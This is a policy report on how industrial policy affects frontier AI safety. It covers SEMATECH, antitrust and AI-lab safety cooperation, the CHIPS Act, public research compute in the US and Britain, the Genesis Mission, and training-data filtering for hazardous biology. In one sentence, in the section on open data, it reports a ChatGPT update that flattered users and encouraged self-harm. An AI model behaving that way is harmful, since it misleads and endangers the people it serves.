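SEMATECH's cap on fees favoured the largest companies, and smaller ones complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. Equipment makers that took the consortium's help had to wait a year before selling the result to non-members, until protests led it to drop the rule in 1991. SEMATECH also moved money from its own laboratory to grants for equipment suppliers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had abandoned its original purpose.

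### The 1984 law behind it

Antitrust law made such cooperation risky. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing the effects on competition. A company that loses a private antitrust suit normally owes three times the damage it caused.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 softened both rules for joint research. A court must judge a research venture on its reasonableness, under the U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard* (2024). Ventures can also limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages, interest and legal costs, according to The IT Law Wiki, if they notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, and the U.S. Code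 lists stronger American competitiveness among the purposes of that change. The law is therefore also a competitiveness measure, and it costs taxpayers almost nothing.

### Did members cut their own research?

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies underinvest in research that also helps their rivals, and the consortium commits them to doing more, so total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, companies had been paying separately for the same work, and the consortium lets them pay for it once, so spending should fall.

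Irwin and Klenow compared six SEMATECH members with 65 other American companies classed as chip makers, using accounts from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for each company's previous research spending, its age, the year and its fixed characteristics. Membership lowered research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, they calculated that membership reduced research spending by about $300 million a year, which cut the industry's total by 9 percent.

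That figure already includes members' contributions to the consortium. If members contributed about $100 million a year, their own laboratories must have spent about $400 million less, twice the consortium's budget. Irwin and Klenow took the fall in spending as support for the sharing hypothesis and argued that it didn't justify a subsidy, since companies would benefit from the savings without public help.

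This number is well known but shaky. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow reported one estimate as a cut of about 1 percentage point, but it was really a hundredth of a point. Their estimate that gave larger companies more weight held up, at about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, the margins of error became very large. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending "somewhat".

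They also disputed the interpretation. Two companies might each need to finish the same three preliminary projects before starting a profitable one of their own. If neither can justify the full cost alone, splitting the preliminary work may lead both to go ahead, which raises total research spending. So sharing can increase research when the joint work complements what companies do privately, but it reduces research when the joint work replaces private projects.

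The evidence is mixed on whether members would have funded SEMATECH without the subsidy. Tech Monitor reported that in 1992, when the Pentagon planned to cut its funding, ten of the twelve industrial members refused to make up the difference. But after the subsidy ended in 1996, members paid more than they had before. By then they valued the consortium enough to fund it themselves, though that does not prove they would have founded it without public money.

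SEMATECH does not deserve most of the credit for the industry's recovery. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar fell, Japan signed a trade agreement and demand shifted towards microprocessors in the same period. They found that SEMATECH had no clear effect on investment or productivity. *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, is more favourable. It concludes that SEMATECH showed such an alliance can improve an industry's technological position, but leaves open whether anyone could repeat it.

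### What this means for paying rivals to share safety research

Research spending can fall without reducing what companies learn, for example when fourteen companies share the results of one test instead of each running it. The effect on safety depends on how they spend the savings.

Suppose five AI companies each spend $100 million a year on safety, of which $20 million pays for near-identical tests. If they build the tests once and split the bill, each pays $4 million and saves $16 million. A company becomes safer if it spends the saving on other safety work. If it spends the money on training instead, it has the same safety research as before but a more capable model to protect, so its safety margin shrinks. A public subsidy for the joint tests would increase the saving but would not determine how companies use it.

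Joint research may work better for safety than for chip making. The economic theory that Flamm and Wang review predicts that coordination raises research spending when the results spill over heavily to rivals, and lowers it when they do not. Work that prevents a catastrophe benefits everyone, so companies acting alone probably do too little of it, and a binding joint commitment could increase the total. A venture that let each member choose how much to pay would invite free riding.

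A government could therefore require each member to pay a fee and maintain its own safety spending. SEMATECH charged a fee but did not restrict how members used their other research budgets. GAO, Congress's auditor, did suggest a condition of this general kind, which would have made further funding depend on members building long-term relationships with their suppliers. A condition on safety spending would be harder to enforce because it would need the same technical auditors as a safety voucher.

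### The 2026 dispute over safety talks

Six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, already share some information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that fear of antitrust suits keeps them from cooperating much more. Its main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The Forum's director testified that distillation by Chinese developers had helped shrink the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. He also said that antitrust concerns had kept Forum members from discussing how to counter it.

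The 1984 law helps less than its history suggests. It would suit a jointly owned safety laboratory with a contract and a staff, but researchers at two companies who need to compare notes on a newly found weakness within days have no formal venture to notify. Advance clearance from the antitrust agencies can take months, and the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They were rewriting the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

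An agreement to slow down is even riskier, because a court may see it as rivals restricting output, a classic antitrust offence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a legal analysis, lists output restrictions among the concerns that safety collaboration raises.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would cover both kinds of cooperation. It would let companies exchange information and help on listed dangers, such as biological weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay training or release if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and the scope of the delay. A company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce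 the risk. The government could still stop an agreement that was likely to increase danger overall. The notices would stay secret, so the public might never learn what the companies had agreed. The Just Security article supports the bill and comes from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors.

On September 12 Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, though OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption. Six days later four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying users. They argued that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require gives customers less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims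 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The racing models suggest that a company with close rivals would rarely do so. But the plaintiffs' worry has a long history, since industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

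Washington reacted coolly, although Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. The FTC chair doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implied.

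Most antitrust experts who answered a November survey opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several thought the rule of reason could already separate real safety cooperation from collusion. One disagreed, citing a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers to argue that courts are not allowed to weigh public safety against lost competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and does not give the number of respondents, so the survey is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

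Guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so customers and state governments can still sue, as customers did in September. In 2014 the agencies reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law the next year. The Schiff-Banks bill would give a company a defence in such a suit, but the company would still have to go to court and prove its case. Even if the bill passed, a cautious lawyer might therefore approve shared test methods but block a joint pause.

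### What the CHIPS Act pays, and on what terms

SEMATECH paid for research, while the CHIPS Act pays mainly for factories. The act set aside $39 billion in grants and other incentives for chip plants and $11 billion for research, and created a tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost of a plant and its equipment. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for plants that enter service in 2026 or later, but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026. The credit has no overall cap, so its cost depends on how much companies build. By late 2024 they had announced projects worth more than $400 billion. A 25 percent credit on half that sum would cost $50 billion, about twice the $24 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expected.

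The grants come with more conditions than the tax credit does:

- A recipient may not materially expand advanced chip making in China for ten years, and may not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign entities.
- The Commerce Department pays in stages, as the company reports that it has met construction and production milestones.
- A company with a grant above $150 million must share part of any profit far above its forecast, up to 75 percent of the grant.
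- Applicants for these large grants also had to plan for their workers' childcare.

The Intel deal shows how easily the government can change the terms of a grant. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had promised but not yet paid. In return it dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. It took no seat on the board. The government could drop a safety condition in the same way whenever a recipient became too important to punish.

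### What the money has bought

The most quoted evaluation of the CHIPS Act is a 2024 forecast by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' lobby. They projected that the United States would hold 14 percent of world chip-making capacity in 2032 with the Act and 8 percent without it, compared with 10 percent in 2022. The Act's estimated effect is therefore 6 percentage points, but the estimate comes from an industry that benefits from the subsidy, and much of the capacity does not exist yet.

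Individual projects are harder to credit to the Act. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, two years before the Act passed. It later raised its planned investment to $65 billion and won a $6.6 billion grant, then promised another $100 billion in 2025 under the threat of tariffs and with no new grant. The Act probably sped up and enlarged these investments, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from those of tariffs, pressure from customers and the AI boom. Intel, by contrast, won a grant of almost $8 billion but still postponed its Ohio plant from 2025 to 2030 or later.

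Chips from TSMC's Arizona plant also cost 5 to 20 percent more than those from Taiwan, according to a 2025 statement by Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD. Much of the subsidy therefore pays for making chips in the United States rather than for making them cheaper.

### Who gains when chips are scarce

The previous section's model of half-price compute took the price of compute as given. That assumption fails when factories are already full. Suppose sellers have 100 chips and every buyer gets a 20 percent refund. Buyers bid more until the list price has risen by 25 percent. After the refund, each buyer pays what it paid before, the number of chips is unchanged, and the sellers receive the whole subsidy. If only some buyers get the refund, they buy chips that the others would have bought, and the price still rises.

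Memory in 2026 is close to this case. AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which uses roughly three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 and phone shipments to fall by about 14 percent (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). A subsidy for AI compute would now mostly raise the profits of the few companies that make memory and divert more memory from phones.

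Funding factories has the opposite effect, but it takes years. TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than four years from announcement to production. Micron, the only large American memory maker, won a grant of about $6 billion in December 2024 for plants in Idaho and New York. It expects production to start at the first Idaho plant in 2027 and in New York around 2030, so neither can ease the 2026 shortage. If AI demand slackens by then, the plants could add to a glut, making compute cheaper just when a government might want the industry to slow down.

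### Effect on developers' compute costs

Even under generous assumptions, the CHIPS Act would have made compute only about 3 percent cheaper. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, spends about a quarter of its sales revenue on production. If the Act had cut that cost by a quarter and Nvidia had passed on the entire saving, chip prices would have fallen by about 6 percent, and compute prices by half as much if chips are half the cost of compute. The true effect so far must be much smaller, because most AI chips still come from Taiwan, those made in Arizona cost more, and Nvidia has no reason to cut prices while it has more orders than chips. Even the halving of compute prices examined earlier changed safety by a percentage point or less in most cases. SEMATECH lost its public funding in 1996, long before anyone trained a frontier model, so any effect on today's compute costs is too remote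 to measure.

None of the main conditions in either programme concerned AI safety. SEMATECH's terms covered money, membership and access to equipment, and the CHIPS Act's covered China, milestones, profits and workers. Chip makers do not train frontier models, so a safety condition would have had to affect their customers, for instance by reserving some subsidised chips for safety research.

Neither programme has measurably raised or eroded frontier AI safety. The evidence for this is fairly strong on compute costs, where the effect is small even under generous assumptions. Paying rivals to share safety research would probably raise safety if they had to keep up their own safety spending, but the evidence for that is weak, consisting of theory and one disputed estimate from another industry.

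## Public computers for researchers in the United States and Britain

Compute vouchers and chip subsidies go to companies with a commercial reason to build more powerful AI or the chips it needs. The United States and Britain also give computing time to universities, public bodies and small firms, most of which will never train a frontier model. If some of them study safety, this adds to safety knowledge without paying frontier developers to go faster. The benefit depends on how much of the computing time goes to safety researchers and on who uses everyone else's results.

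### The American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data, AI models and technical help that other organisations own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies. NSF says the pilot has since supported more than 800 research projects and involved over 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has served about 900 research teams and educators.

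The pilot ran mostly on donations and on machines that federal agencies already had. At launch, Nvidia pledged about $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. A federal task force had estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Applicants submit a short proposal, and if reviewers approve it, the programme matches them with a public machine or a partner's credits.

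The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF decided to make it permanent. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with its counterpart in Texas. At $7 million a year, the award pays for a single portal, user support, training and coordination, but not a large stock of chips, so researchers will still depend on what agencies and companies contribute.

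A separate programme addresses the shortage of computers outside the big research centres. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and charities will jointly expand access to computing and train technical staff. The programme's stated purpose is scientific discovery, not AI safety.

### The British programme

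Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) runs on state-funded computers. According to the UK government, Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the cost of the first stage at £250 million and that of the planned twentyfold expansion from 2025 to 2030 at more than £1 billion.

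UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, awards the time through several routes, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes the smallest and largest routes, UKRI guidance covers a route for start-ups and other innovators, and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* invited medium-sized scientific projects.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Length of project | Largest award, as time on all of Isambard-AI |
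|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | up to 3 months | 2 hours |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium firms | up to 20,000 | up to 3 months | 4 hours |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 28 hours |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 8 days |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 11 days |

Assessors on the Innovator route consider a project's potential to advance AI research, its use of resources and its ethics, according to Startup Mag. They fund the top tier first. Middle-tier projects that pass a quality threshold may enter a partial lottery for the remaining hours.

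### How much goes to safety

Probably only a few percent of either country's public computing goes to safety, security or interpretability (the study of how models work internally). This estimate is inferred from the calls for proposals, not from a count of projects.

In Britain, the priority areas for Isambard-AI's largest application route are materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven discovery. A safety researcher could apply under the last of these, or through the smaller general routes, but would compete with all other applicants.

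NAIRR's stated goals give safety more weight. They include advancing AI interpretability, security and trust. Its first call, in 2024, concentrated on safe and trustworthy AI, though later calls were open to science more widely. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists up to $1 million in credits for safety research, which matches an offer OpenAI made at NAIRR's launch. The credits pay for using OpenAI's models, not for training new ones. The offer is worth 2 percent of what Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged at the same time for all kinds of research.

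Britain does more for safety outside the general calls. UK AISI has priority access to AIRR, and in 2025 its Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control, offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. According to Collins (2026), *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, the government also wants to put £100 million into a laboratory to protect against AI-assisted biological threats, with £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

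### Nvidia's 250 million dollars

In October 2026 Nvidia made the largest pledge of general safety compute in Britain, promising $250 million of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Ministers welcomed the pledge as support for British AI, but it is a private gift rather than a competitiveness measure.

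Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that Nvidia will provide $50 million a year in computing time, not cash, through its British cloud partners. Nvidia announced the pledge before agreeing on the providers, technical design or commercial terms, so the pledge was not a contract. The research will cover secure agents, threats to them, and the security of open models, which anyone can download.

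Most of the computing time will go to the wider British safety community. The rest will go to Imperial College London, for safety engineering and robotics, and to two new laboratories whose main purpose isn't safety. The University of Oxford (2026) says its laboratory, BOLD, will search for new kinds of AI that do not depend on ever-larger neural networks. SOFAIR, led by University College London, will build open-source AI that runs on ordinary hardware, according to the UK government.

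Nvidia intends its compute to be used only for safety research, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). But a laboratory that works on both safety and new kinds of AI can easily count a training job as either. The terms are not yet settled, so they could still require each recipient to log what it uses the chips for, as Dean and Larsen propose for frontier developers.

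### Next to one frontier training run

These programmes provide far less computing power than frontier developers use. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost about $490 million. Each of Isambard-AI's chips includes a GPU of roughly that class. Running nonstop, the machine would supply about 48 million hours a year, so it would need about five years to train Grok 4. UKRI's largest award would cover about 0.6 percent of that training run.

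The planned expansion would change this less than it seems. Twenty Isambard-AIs would equal about 110,000 H100s, or 6 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025. Commercial projects are already larger than the current public ones. NVIDIA, for example, has announced one British site with more than 24,000 newer GPUs.

At the $2 per chip-hour implied by the Grok 4 estimate, Nvidia's pledge of $50 million a year would buy about 25 million chip-hours, half of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. The full five years would pay for half of one Grok 4 training run. Anthropic spends $50 million on compute in about 11 hours.

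The pledge is substantial for safety research, though. If safety projects get 5 percent of Isambard-AI's time, they use about 2.4 million hours a year, and Nvidia's compute would add ten times as much. The pledge is also worth about 3 percent of what Anthropic may spend on safety compute in a year.

### What can a small machine study?

Outside researchers can do a lot of safety work with little compute. The smallest British award would run eight GPUs for 52 days, enough to study the internals of many open models, test their safeguards or try new ways of detecting deception. Larger awards let researchers train models of several sizes and check whether a safety method that works on a small model also works on a bigger one.

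Researchers cannot use Isambard-AI to find out how dangerous behaviour emerges during a frontier training run, because that would require a run of that size or records from a company that had done one. More chips would not give them access to unreleased models. Developers' credits can help researchers test the strongest released models, but usually do not let them see or change the models' internals.

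The British laboratories have chosen their research with these limits in mind. The University of Oxford argues that Britain cannot win by outspending the largest companies on data and compute, so BOLD will look for a different approach. This is a sensible way for a small country to compete, but if it succeeds, the laboratory will also advance AI capability.

### When results flow back into capability

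Frontier developers can read the results that public researchers publish, and some of those results will make models more capable. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method later helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

Much of the work on public machines is not safety research. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes start-ups that use Isambard-AI to build an agentic language model and self-improving systems. Another start-up, Prima Mente, is training models on biological data to study Alzheimer's disease. Such projects fit AIRR's purpose, which includes strengthening British industry.

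Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model of the race can be used to weigh the two effects. Published safety findings raise every developer's productivity at safety work (A), and published capability findings raise every developer's productivity at performance work (B). If the developers are identical, the outcome depends on A/B^θ, so for small changes safety rises if the percentage gain in A is more than θ times the gain in B.

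The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example of cheaper compute, in which two developers each start with a 90 percent chance of safety.

| Tradeoff θ | Public research doubles A | Public research doubles B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 | 92.4% | 86.6% |

No public computer will double either number, so the direction of each effect matters more than its size. Better safety knowledge helps at every value of θ, but cheaper compute helps only when θ is low. Doubling A would raise the chance of safety to 94.7 percent if developers kept their spending the same, but they offset part of the gain by moving some compute from safety to performance. The risk compensation that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe could cause a larger offset.

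The same model gives a rough estimate of how much of a public computer's AI research must be on safety. The estimate assumes that the industry spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety, as Anthropic did in July, and the rest on capability. It also assumes that an hour on a public machine is as productive as an hour at a company. Because the safety field is so much smaller, an extra hour of safety research enlarges it by about 16 times the proportion by which an extra hour of capability research enlarges that field. With θ at 1, a public programme breaks even when safety gets 6 percent of the hours spent on safety and capability research combined. The figure is about 3 percent if θ is 0.5 and 9 percent if θ is 1.5.

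Hours spent on fusion or new materials count as neither safety nor AI capability research. If a fifth of a public computer's time went to capability research, safety research would need only a little over 1 percent of the total time to break even at θ = 1. Both countries may well devote at least that share to safety.

The estimate leaves out some differences that could have the opposite effect. Safety researchers outside the developers lack access to the most advanced models, which may make their hours less productive. Developers also have a stronger commercial reason to adopt a finding that improves their products than one that only makes them safer.

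### Depending on the donor

Donated compute saves taxpayers money, but it gives the donor some influence over the research. Nvidia's pledge pays Nvidia's partners for time on Nvidia chips, and Dina reports that the research will use two Nvidia products for running and securing AI agents. Researchers who write their software for those products will find it expensive to switch. Some recipients already had ties to Nvidia, which had given BOLD's teams grants, computing and engineering help, according to the University of Oxford.

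A supplier can also influence which questions researchers ask. Nvidia has good reason to pay for research on agent security, because it gains if agents become safe enough for more businesses to buy, but it has much less reason to pay for research on whether developers should use fewer chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have a more direct conflict of interest when they provide the credits for testing their own models, because a researcher who depends on those credits may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

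Competition between donors helps a little. Scientific Computing World's *AMD to support Oxford-led BOLD lab with up to £5m in compute* reports that AMD, Nvidia's main rival, may provide compute to the same laboratory for 18 months. Public ownership helps more, because although Isambard-AI also runs on Nvidia chips, UKRI decides who uses them and Nvidia can't withdraw them if it dislikes a finding. A government that accepts donated compute could ask for similar protection, with an independent panel choosing the projects and researchers guaranteed the right to publish.

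Donors also show their priorities by where they give the most. Five days before the British pledge, Nvidia committed $1 billion to American science, and companies have offered $2.4 billion in tools and credits for the Genesis Mission, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*.

Public computers probably raise frontier safety slightly, because they support safety research outside the leading developers without paying those developers to go faster. The evidence is weak. It rests on the terms of the programmes and a simple model, and Britain's first evaluation covers only how AIRR was set up and began operating.

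## The Genesis Mission and the opening of government data

Public computers let researchers train and study models. The Genesis Mission also offers computing, but its distinctive contribution is scientific data that federal agencies have collected over decades. President Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the US Department of Energy runs it. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years (Department of Energy, 2025).

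### What the order set up

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), presents the programme as part of a race for global dominance in AI. It creates an American Science and Security Platform that will combine the department's supercomputers and cloud computing with datasets, AI agents and robotic laboratories. Researchers will use it to train scientific foundation models, which learn the general patterns of a field such as biology or materials science before being adapted to particular tasks. The data will come from federal agencies, open collections, private companies and simulations run on the department's computers.

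The Energy Secretary had 120 days to choose the initial datasets and 270 days, until late August 2026, to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge. The challenges had to span fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so the programme reaches frontier developers directly. A wider consortium followed in May 2026 and had more than 340 members by July, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Microsoft promised $60 million, two-thirds of it in cloud and AI credits for researchers.

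That month the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and the first 278 projects. The money will pay for research awards, facilities and specialised datasets, and will come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, so some of the $5 billion will probably displace other research. The whole sum would cover about six weeks of Anthropic's compute spending at its recent rate. The programme is more likely to affect frontier developers through its data than through its money.

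### Who may use the data

The order requires outside partners to meet uniform standards for data access and cybersecurity, and to comply with the laws on classified information, privacy and export control. The Energy Secretary must also set up procedures for vetting users and write standard agreements on data use, model sharing and the ownership of inventions.

These rules guard against theft and leaks. They do not require anyone to test what a model can do after training on the data, or to sort datasets by the danger they could add to a model. Classification already covers the obvious cases in nuclear physics, but biology has no comparable system, and researchers have published most of its data openly. A vetted company could therefore follow every rule and still train a model with a dangerous skill.

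The agreements on model sharing may matter more than the vetting. A model retains some of the information in its training data, so a partner that takes the trained model also takes part of the data's value, even if the raw files never leave the platform.

### Why a dataset differs from a subsidy

A compute voucher can be spent only once, but 157 companies can train on the same dataset at almost no extra cost, and each gets the full benefit. A voucher lowers the price of compute, while a dataset changes how much a developer gets from each unit of it. A dataset therefore works like published research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it makes developers safer if it helps safety work and less safe if it helps performance work.

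Opening government data is harder to reverse than granting a subsidy, because a government can't recall files that people have already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with AI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because every downloaded copy runs independently of OpenAI.

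A dataset open to every American developer, like a general subsidy, may lengthen the national lead without changing any company's lead over its domestic rivals. The size of the effect is uncertain because frontier models are trained mainly on text and code, and fusion simulations or satellite readings may help a specialised model far more than a general one.

### Training a model without hazardous biology

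The best evidence that the choice of training data affects safety comes from an experiment by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and UK AISI. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone tried to train it on the subject.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) apiece. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms linked to hazardous biology, about 8 percent of the total. The strictest version removed all of these documents. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored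 those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing that training took.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without containing it. A model could score 46 percent on the test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore kept only the questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone, and added a version that scored each answer separately.

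On the separately scored version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. They withstood 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on hazardous text, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless text did not restore the hazardous knowledge either, though it quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard.

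A filtered model could still use hazardous information that someone gives it, and no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. They also note that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training. They hope that attackers will struggle to get good hazardous data. WMDP, a harmless stand-in for such data, cost more than $200,000 to build, so a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. If they are right, a government that published such a collection would remove the main obstacle to undoing the filtering.

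### Does filtering hold up in bigger models?

The 6.9-billion-parameter models are far smaller than frontier models and did not match other open models of their size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering changes with scale, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology.

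Filtering worked better as the models grew. In the largest model, removing individual medical tokens left it as weak at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents left it as weak as one trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found that it learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model. This answers the common worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse to help with it.

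Casper and colleagues, however, cite a study in which filtering made little difference to gpt-oss, and they suspect the details of the filter matter. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so outsiders can't tell why one attempt worked and another failed. Across the studies, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, but it works poorly for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness. It may also be of little use in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

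The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar judgement and adds that filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data. Nobody yet knows whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from harmless ones.

Within those limits, filtering can weaken the tradeoff between safety and performance, which most measures don't change. A model that never learned virology can get better at programming without becoming much more dangerous in virology.

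The cost is also small. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to less than $6,000. A developer with a hundred times as much text would pay around $600,000 if the cost rose in proportion.

### Biological models without the viruses

Data matters even more for models trained on DNA or proteins instead of text. A genomic model only continues a sequence and cannot refuse a request as a chatbot can. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, argues that because such a model cannot tell what its user intends, safety depends mostly on outside controls, including the choice of training data.

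Evo 2 is the best-known test. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, built it with Nvidia and several universities, training it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model predicted the DNA of those viruses poorly. Its predictions of how mutations affect human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements, although it did well on bacterial and human proteins.

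According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), training the institute's model took several months on more than 2,000 H100s. Four months would be about 6 million chip-hours, roughly 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A university consortium could afford that, so compute is a weak barrier to building a powerful biological model, and access to data is a stronger one.

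Data exclusion by one developer offers incomplete protection. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that later training on withheld sequences restored part of Evo 2's ability with human viruses. Developers also differ in what they exclude. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, filtered viral sequences out of its open version, while *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model deliberately trained on viruses. Its developers judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its data infect humans. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, another model built for virology, and cites the safety-related gaps in Evo and ESM as one reason such models have been of limited use to virologists.

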